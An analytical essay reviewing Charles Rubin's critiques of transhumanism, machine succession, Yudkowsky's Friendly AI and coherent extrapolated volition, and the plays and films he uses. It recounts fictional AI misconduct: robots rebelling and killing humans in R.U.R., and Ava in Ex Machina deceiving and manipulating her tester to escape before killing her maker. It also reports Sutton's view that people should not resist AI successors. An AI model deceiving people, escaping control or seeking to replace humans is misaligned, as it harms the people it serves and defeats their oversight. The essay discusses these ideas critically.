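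Rubin's own view is that all human beings have equal dignity by birth, but that some actions deserve more honour than others. He discusses a man who called himself Cat Man and used tattoos and surgery to look like a cat. Rubin would allow this, but sees no duty to respect the man for it.

Bostrom's essay *Dignity and Enhancement* distinguishes two meanings of dignity. Human Dignity is the basis of the moral status all persons share. Dignity as a Quality is a form of excellence people have in different degrees. Bostrom takes his account of this quality from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with composure, restraint and serenity. Some enhancements would increase it, for example by strengthening self-control. Greater empathy might reduce it, because someone who felt everyone's suffering could find it hard to stay calm. Composure that comes from a calming drug can still be genuine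 if the choice to take it reflects the person's deepest wishes.

Bostrom also imagines a seventeenth-century English aristocrat visiting the present. The visitor admires the medicine but is appalled that the old order of ranks and loyalties is gone. Bostrom infers that any society a few centuries from now would probably look undignified to people today, even without enhancement. The example weakens Rubin's use of the lemur because it gives another reason to treat a visitor's horror as poor evidence about the society visited.

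Bostrom ends by describing a "Plastic World", whose inhabitants can reshape themselves and their surroundings almost at will. With the urgent problems solved, they could attend to "quiet values" such as the dignity of a redwood forest. They would have a "dignity of the strong", which means restraining themselves when little else restrains them.

Rubin replied in a commentary, also republished in The New Atlantis. He points out that Kolnai was an anti-utopian who thought dignity required people to endure things they had not chosen. People with almost unlimited power over themselves would have little to endure. Rubin compares them with the people of a mechanised society in George Orwell's *The Road to Wigan Pier*, whom Orwell expected to become "little fat men" because they no longer needed to be fit. Rubin thinks self-restraint would likewise become a rare hobby in Plastic World.

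Rubin's objection is serious but not quite fair to the essay. He accuses Bostrom of failing to confront Kolnai's warning against a scientifically redesigned world, although Bostrom quotes that warning and builds his last section around it. Bostrom also notes that Kolnai did not count sustained efforts at reform as undignified. The inhabitants of Plastic World still have to contend with scarce resources and other people's wishes, so they are not free of every outside constraint, contrary to what Rubin suggests. But Rubin is right that Bostrom gives them no strong reason to restrain themselves. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that it is hard to predict whether anyone would heed the quiet values.

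### *Eclipse of Man*

In *Eclipse of Man* (2014), Rubin adds a history to these arguments. He starts with the Marquis de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher who expected science to keep improving human life. He then turns to nineteenth-century writers such as Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian who wanted science to resurrect the dead, and then to J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal in the 1920s. Bernal imagined part-mechanical posthumans watching over the ordinary people left on Earth. Later chapters cover the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale) and Moravec's and Kurzweil's machines.

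Rubin connects these writers through a crisis in the idea of progress. Thomas Malthus had argued that population tends to outrun food supply, and Charles Darwin that species compete, change and die out. Their arguments made it harder to believe that human beings as they were could keep improving their lives indefinitely. Some writers concluded that humanity would have to leave the Earth or become something else. On this account, transhumanism arose from doubts about an old hope for progress, not just from computers.

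Rubin draws much of his evidence about what such a change would be like from fiction. He opens chapters with his own short stories and discusses novels at length. *To Be, Or Not To Be (Human)*, Catholic World Report's review of the book, describes one of these novels, Clarke's *Childhood's End*, in which kindly aliens end war and poverty to prepare for the next step in evolution. Human children then merge into a single mind, and the Earth is destroyed. In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, nanotechnology makes almost anything possible, and the most successful societies are the ones that practise restraint. Lists of future powers usually omit what particular people might lose through a promised improvement. A novel can show this, though it cannot show what posthumans would value.

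In the last chapter, Rubin discusses paintings of Icarus, who flew too near the sun and fell. In Pieter Bruegel's version, a ploughman keeps working as Icarus drowns. Rubin argues that the continuity of ordinary work and family life lets people judge whether a change is progress. He thinks they should carry the past and present into the future rather than judge the present by an imagined future. He also expects imperfect people to pass on their faults to whatever they create.

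### The reviews

The most hostile review came from the historian Nathaniel Comfort, in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* (2016). He complains that Rubin builds his case in a "peculiarly haphazard way", choosing a few novels and speculative books without showing that they represent the movement. He thinks the search for extraterrestrials is an especially poor choice because it does not involve altering human beings. He also estimates that a third of the book is plot summary. When Rubin recommends modesty, Comfort asks, "Scale back to where?" He would prefer an argument from humility. Biology keeps turning out to be more complicated than scientists thought, so he expects that people who tried to direct their own evolution would almost certainly make a mess of it.

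Rubin answered in The New Atlantis that plot summaries take up about nine of 215 pages, and that Comfort had mistaken close reading for summary. He also complained that the review never mentions Malthus and Darwin, who hold the book together. His reply to the argument from humility is good. If redesigning people is merely difficult, the objection weakens as scientists learn more, and it leaves open whether they should do it. But Rubin does not say in his reply how modest people ought to be, or explain why he chose these authors, so Comfort's criticism of that choice stands.

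Michael Palmer, a school technology director, objected to the word "extinction". In his 2016 review for a social studies journal, he argued that people who moved into space or improved their bodies would be evolving or dividing into new groups. "Extinction" suggests that everyone dies, while many transhumanists imagine descendants who differ from their ancestors. Rubin can reply that if those descendants differ enough, no human beings remain, whatever the process is called. The word fits Moravec's machines well, but it is a poor description of people with longer lives and better memories unless Rubin is also right that small changes will lead to large ones.

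The favourable reviews came mostly from conservative publications, and some also raised objections. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books praised the book's seriousness but wanted it to be more systematic. He or she also doubted that what is good for posthumans would be as mysterious as Rubin claims, because truth, beauty and virtue would still be good, and even posthumans could not all be famous or all own the same beach. If that is right, people can judge a posthuman world, and could condemn a bad one with more confidence than Rubin's argument allows.

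In the review *Rebooting Human Nature*, a Law & Liberty writer whom Rubin thanks in his book found his account of ordinary life moving but asked how it could dissuade people drawn to a grand vision. Jerry Salyer, in Catholic World Report, recommended the book without reservation and then argued that transhumanism grows naturally out of American liberalism, which holds that people may remake themselves as they choose. Rubin appeals to James Madison and the Declaration of Independence against the transhumanists. If Salyer is right, the political tradition Rubin relies on is also one of the causes of transhumanism.

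### Machine succession today

At least one of the most respected researchers in artificial intelligence still welcomes machine successors. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that AI can be seen as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto has reported his view that people should not resist the rise of AI systems, which might become their "successors". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, he told a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that fear of AI was "exaggerated" and that some who stoke it benefit from it.

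Some of Rubin's arguments apply to Sutton better than others. *The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience*, a blogger's summary of Sutton's 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that Sutton expects digital intelligences or AI-augmented humans to inherit much of humanity's power. A digital successor need not be a copy of anyone, so Rubin's doubts about pattern identity do not apply to that half of the prediction. Rubin's reply to the argument from evolution applies directly, because calling a change inevitable does not show that it is good.

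Sutton also argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Rubin's 2003 essay is mostly about what people would lose, and it contains little that answers this claim about what they might owe to machines.

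## Moral machines, human responsibility and the soul

In 2003 Rubin wrote about machines that would replace people. In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), an essay for The New Atlantis, he turned to machines built to serve people. He discussed machine morality, the project of building machines that make acceptable moral decisions on their own, and asked what would follow even if it succeeded. Supporters of the project expected machines to care for the old, watch the streets for crime and eventually plan military defences, so they wanted to be sure the machines would decide well.

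Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one way to do this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Friendly AI is his name for an artificial intelligence built so that it wants to benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. It does what people ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and it causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to have these aims as its own because he assumed that nobody could force a much cleverer mind to follow rules. He mostly tried to design a system that could learn which actions are good, at first by asking its programmers about hypothetical cases, and spent little effort listing those actions himself.

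Rubin also discusses *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen. They doubted that engineers could program morality as a set of rules or virtues, and preferred a machine that would develop morally much like a child. Rubin describes all these writers as focused on a glorious post-human future. That description fits Yudkowsky but not Allen, who wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that he was sceptical of the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to rapidly overtake human intelligence.

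### Who teaches the machine?

Rubin first objects that the programmers who would teach a machine ethics know no more about the subject than anyone else. A wider team of scholars would disagree among themselves, and a machine that learned from them would inherit their disagreements. It might end up about as confused as most people, though it would think faster. Rubin thinks that is too low a standard for a machine with great power over human lives. A machine that developed like a child would have to be free to act yet unable to do the many things it had learned not to do, and Rubin doubts that it would be both.

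Rubin next criticises judging the machine by its behaviour. Yudkowsky did not mind if a Friendly AI had inhuman reasons for its actions, as long as people would call those actions friendly. Rubin compares this to a robot that smiles through a process unrelated to what makes people smile. But judging the machine this way requires someone to know which actions are friendly, and Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid specifying that.

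Finally, Rubin supposes that the machine is morally better than people. Some of its decisions would then look wrong to people, as a parent's decisions do to a child. People could not tell whether a shocking decision was a moral insight or a malfunction, and following the machine's reasoning might take them many lifetimes. Rubin had suggested in 2003 that advanced benevolence might look like malevolence. He now adds that people would have to trust the machine on faith, and he finds this ironic in materialists who refuse to trust God because the world seems so imperfect.

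Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the magazine, supported Rubin in a response, *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a child asking a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. By Yudkowsky's definition the robot should agree, since the child wants the ice cream and eating it causes no involuntary pain or death. But the robot knows that fat and sugar carry risks and that children need some fat. The child may not have had dinner, or may be terribly sad. If he starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. Keiper and Schulman conclude that the robot would have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and law before it could guarantee that it would act well.

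The example works against a guarantee, which is what Keiper and Schulman set out to attack, but it does not show that a robot would make a bad babysitter. A teenage babysitter has not settled these questions either; she follows the parents' rules, uses her judgement and telephones if she is unsure. Their better example is a robot that can save someone from a gunman only by shooting the gunman. More computing power would not help the robot much, because the hard part is deciding how much each outcome matters.

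### What Yudkowsky had already changed

Rubin, Keiper and Schulman all quote Yudkowsky's 2001 text, but he had replaced the part they criticise seven years before they wrote. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. A Friendly AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, from which humanity could choose a different arrangement.

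The change answers much of the objection about programmers. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he had written something similar in 2001. Rubin quotes a question from the 2001 text, "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?", but leaves out Yudkowsky's answer, which begins "Absolutely nobody!" Rubin had also noticed that the 2001 definition assumed a libertarian morality in which each person decides what is good. In 2004 Yudkowsky rejected individual choice as a starting point because it would permanently fix the rules between individuals before anyone knew whether they were right.

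Yudkowsky repeated the point in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post written by December 2008, and complained that readers still thought he wanted programmers to build in their own philosophies. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that wanting a particular procedure is still a personal preference, and that many people would see imposing it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie fairly is not like someone who takes all of it. That is true, but somebody still has to choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky had conceded as much in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Rubin's objection therefore still applies to the designers' choice of method, though no longer to their opinions on each moral question.

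Yudkowsky accepts most of the objection about superior machines. He wrote that something about even a good future is guaranteed to horrify people today, as much of the year 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But the judge would face Rubin's problem, since the judge's horror might come from a mistake in the machine or only from the judge's own limits. Yudkowsky also suggested that wishes too advanced for people to understand should have more power to stop an action than to start one. This safeguard is more useful because a machine built that way could not easily justify drastic action by appealing to a morality beyond human understanding. Before he published the essay, he already had doubts about how firmly to build this safeguard in.

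Rubin had some excuse for using the older text. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, an undated forum thread from around 2011, a reader who found the text through the institute's FAQ asks whether it is still worth reading. One commenter says the newer theory has made it largely obsolete, while others still recommend it. Even so, a critic should address the current version of a theory, and the newer version had been public since 2004.

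Schulman announced both essays on Futurisms, the blog of The New Atlantis, and the readers who commented did not side with Yudkowsky. One complained that Yudkowsky described problems well but never gave specific solutions. Another recalled that Thomas Hobbes had compared the state to an artificial person, and remarked that nobody has yet worked out how to keep a government friendly. The best replies to Rubin were therefore those Yudkowsky had already published.

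### Published values

Rubin's complaint that engineers avoid moral content was fair in 2011, and he later repeated it. When the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter on AI, he objected in the Huffington Post that people in technology debates point to ethical issues and then put off discussing them. The New Atlantis quoted the piece with approval.

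The complaint fits current practice less well, because developers now publish the values they train for. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which covers matters such as honesty and avoiding harm. Models are supposed to follow instructions within limits the company sets, and to consider what the person giving them is trying to achieve. This second requirement resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between what Fred asks for and what he wants, though OpenAI gives the request much more weight than Yudkowsky does.

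Anyone can read this document and argue with it, which is the kind of public debate Rubin had asked for in his work on environmentalism. But publication does not remove the disagreements, since concern for a child's health can still conflict with respect for the child's wishes over a bowl of ice cream. Rubin's question about the teachers still applies because the company decides what goes into the document. His question about behaviour does too, because the document describes what the developers intend and a model may act differently.

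### The robots of *R.U.R.*

Rubin thinks the Czech playwright Karel Čapek understood the problem better ninety years earlier. Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in Prague in January 1921, introduced the word "robot". In the play, an island factory makes robot workers out of artificial living matter. The robots rebel and kill every human except one. Yudkowsky calls stories of this kind silly, because resentment evolved among social animals and a machine would have no reason to feel it. Rubin is more interested in the people who make the robots, and he finds among them five ideas of what a good robot is.

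The company advertises an obedient worker with no will, passion or soul. Its designers left out pain, presumably so the robots would work longer, but without it the robots carelessly damage themselves. Now and then one stops working and gnashes its teeth. The director, Harry Domin, treats this as a production fault, but Rubin suspects overwork.

Domin expects the robots to free people from labour and make goods so plentiful that people "will live only to perfect themselves". He makes people depend on robots in order to free them from depending on nature and on one another. When he mistakenly believes that the rebellion has failed, he plans to build the next robots in separate national factories and teach them to hate each other.

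To Busman, the bookkeeper, a good robot is a profitable product. He believes that demand drives the company, so that nobody in particular is to blame for what it sells.

Helena Glory, a visitor who marries Domin, wants the robots to be people's equals. She persuades the head of research, Dr Gall, to make some of them more human, hoping they will understand people and hate them less. He alters only several hundred, about one in a million, and one of them starts the rebellion.

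Alquist, the company's builder and the last man alive, discovers a robot capable of love. Gall had modelled a robot on Helena. This robot and another, Primus, each beg Alquist to dissect them so that the other can live. He sees them as a new Adam and Eve. Rubin is less sure that Čapek shared this hope.

The play illustrates that people can mean different things by a "good" robot, and that well-meant versions can have bad results when combined. It is poor evidence about what real machines would do, since Čapek chose the ending. Yudkowsky's point about resentment still partly holds, because the rebellion starts with a robot that Gall had deliberately made more irritable.

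### Making machines responsible

Rubin takes his central claim from Domin, who makes himself responsible for changing the human condition so that everyone else can be irresponsible. He thinks the designers of moral machines are doing the same without realising it. They want machines to decide responsibly because they expect to hand decisions over, and each transfer makes the next one easier to imagine. Rubin calls the moral machine "a safe slave" and notes that owning slaves is notoriously bad for the masters' character. The better the machines work, the more people will depend on them. People already depend on power stations, but unlike a power station, a moral machine would make decisions for them, such as how much electricity they should use and for what. Rubin does not think disaster is inevitable, or even the most likely outcome, but he would not count on avoiding it.

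This is the most original argument in the essay because it applies to machines that work as planned, and better engineering would make the problem worse. But Rubin supports it with a play and an analogy, both of which have limits. People already rely on doctors, pilots and judges without giving up all responsibility, because they can check the results and replace someone who does badly. His argument is strongest where they could do neither, as with decisions too fast or too complicated for anyone to review. The analogy with slavery holds only in part because much of what corrupts a slave owner is cruelty to someone who suffers, and Rubin has not shown that a machine would suffer. He also links falling birth rates in advanced societies to the end of childbirth in *R.U.R.*, which Alquist blames on a life without work or need, but those rates fell for decades without moral machines.

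Rubin is wrong to suggest that his opponents have no interest in the question. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed self-reliance among his values. He used the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm with no regard for their liberty, as an example of a lost future. In the 2008 post he imagined a good superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and then vanish. But he refused to build this preference into the machine, because that would impose his own values on everyone. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a life without responsibility, his Friendly AI would presumably provide one, and Rubin's objection would then fully apply.

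### *Ex Machina* and the Turing test

Rubin returns to the makers' motives in *Mind Games* (2017), an essay on Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*. He starts with the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Rubin classes this approach as behaviourism, the school of psychology that ignores what happens inside a mind and studies only how it responds. Turing hid the machine's body because he wanted to test intellect alone.

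In the film a technology billionaire, Nathan, asks a young programmer, Caleb, to test a robot called Ava. Caleb can see that she is a machine, and Nathan wants to know whether he will still feel that she is conscious. Nathan later explains that the real test was whether she could get Caleb to help her escape. She succeeds, and she and another robot, Kyoko, kill Nathan. Ava then leaves Caleb locked in the house, where he will probably starve. Caleb had taken Kyoko for a human servant who spoke no English. She never talks, so she could not have passed Turing's test, but her body language deceived him.

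Rubin notes that Nathan accepts Ava's deception and manipulation of people as proof of a mind, and that Nathan behaves the same way himself. Gratitude to Caleb would have been just as human, but Nathan was not looking for it. Rubin infers that developers with more ordinary motives, such as profit or efficiency, will also select the human behaviour that suits them, and that needy users may accept this partial version as a whole person. The argument improves on his 2011 objection to judging machines by behaviour, because he now explains who chooses the behaviour and why. A film cannot show how common the problem is, and Rubin grants that few serious researchers resemble Nathan.

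### Why "soul"?

Rubin comes closer to the question of what people might owe machines in *Robotic Souls* (2019), which he adapted from a talk at Princeton. He asks what morally important difference would remain if a robot looked and acted like a human being. Rubin prefers to talk about the soul, while most writers would look for the answer in consciousness.

Rubin argues that people came to speak of souls because of ordinary experience. A person feels like the same person while the body changes, a living cat differs from a stone, and a human being differs from a cat. Modern philosophers wanted to explain all this without anything immaterial, so they spoke of consciousness instead. Rubin compares the new word to a promissory note for a complete explanation in terms of matter, which he thinks nobody has yet provided. Specialists still disagree about what consciousness is, and the philosopher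 Daniel Dennett calls it an illusion. Since the mysteries remain, Rubin sees no reason to stop speaking of souls.

Rubin argues that asking whether robots have souls is as reasonable as asking whether they are conscious, though he does not claim that they will have souls. He thinks the question about souls leads more directly to how robots would fit into a good human life. He compares the soul to dark matter, whose effects cosmologists can see without knowing what it is. The comparison overstates the case for the soul, because cosmologists can measure those effects and calculate how much dark matter would produce them. The failure to explain consciousness is no evidence for the soul either. "Consciousness" is probably the better word for deciding what people owe to a machine, because it directs attention to whether the machine can suffer. "Soul" suits Rubin's other question of why so many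 people want machines to provide care and love.

The essay's picture of AI is out of date. Rubin described a collection of narrow systems and wrote that the AI that flies a plane could never drive a car. He described machines that could converse like an educated person as a minor interest among developers, though he thought much broader abilities might come. A single model can now discuss almost any subject, write software and prove theorems. This makes his argument more relevant, because he had suggested that people might recognise "true" AI by whether they could hold a human conversation with it, and that the question of consciousness would then return.

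### Companions

Rubin expects robot companions to fail people in one of two ways. A companion may disappoint its user when its lack of humanity eventually shows. Or it may never disappoint, because the user no longer wants the complications of other people and has come to expect so little of a relationship that the machine is good enough. Rubin asks whether anyone should have been happy for Caleb if he had gone off with Ava and never grown up enough to love a real woman.

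Rubin was thinking of robots with human bodies, but machine companions have mostly arrived as chatbots. In 2017 he put great weight on the body as a reason people believe in another mind, but many people now seem not to need a companion to have a body. He also wrote that closing the emotional distance between people and machines depends at least as much on human need as on the machine's behaviour, and the popularity of chatbots supports that claim.

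Researchers have found that heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness, but this does not establish a cause. Chatbots may make people lonelier, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or another problem may cause both.

The association is also weak evidence about the companion that never disappoints. Rubin worries there about people who are satisfied with too little, and satisfied people do not report a problem. Researchers could test this better by following the same people for several years and recording whether those who start using an AI companion later look for fewer friends or partners.
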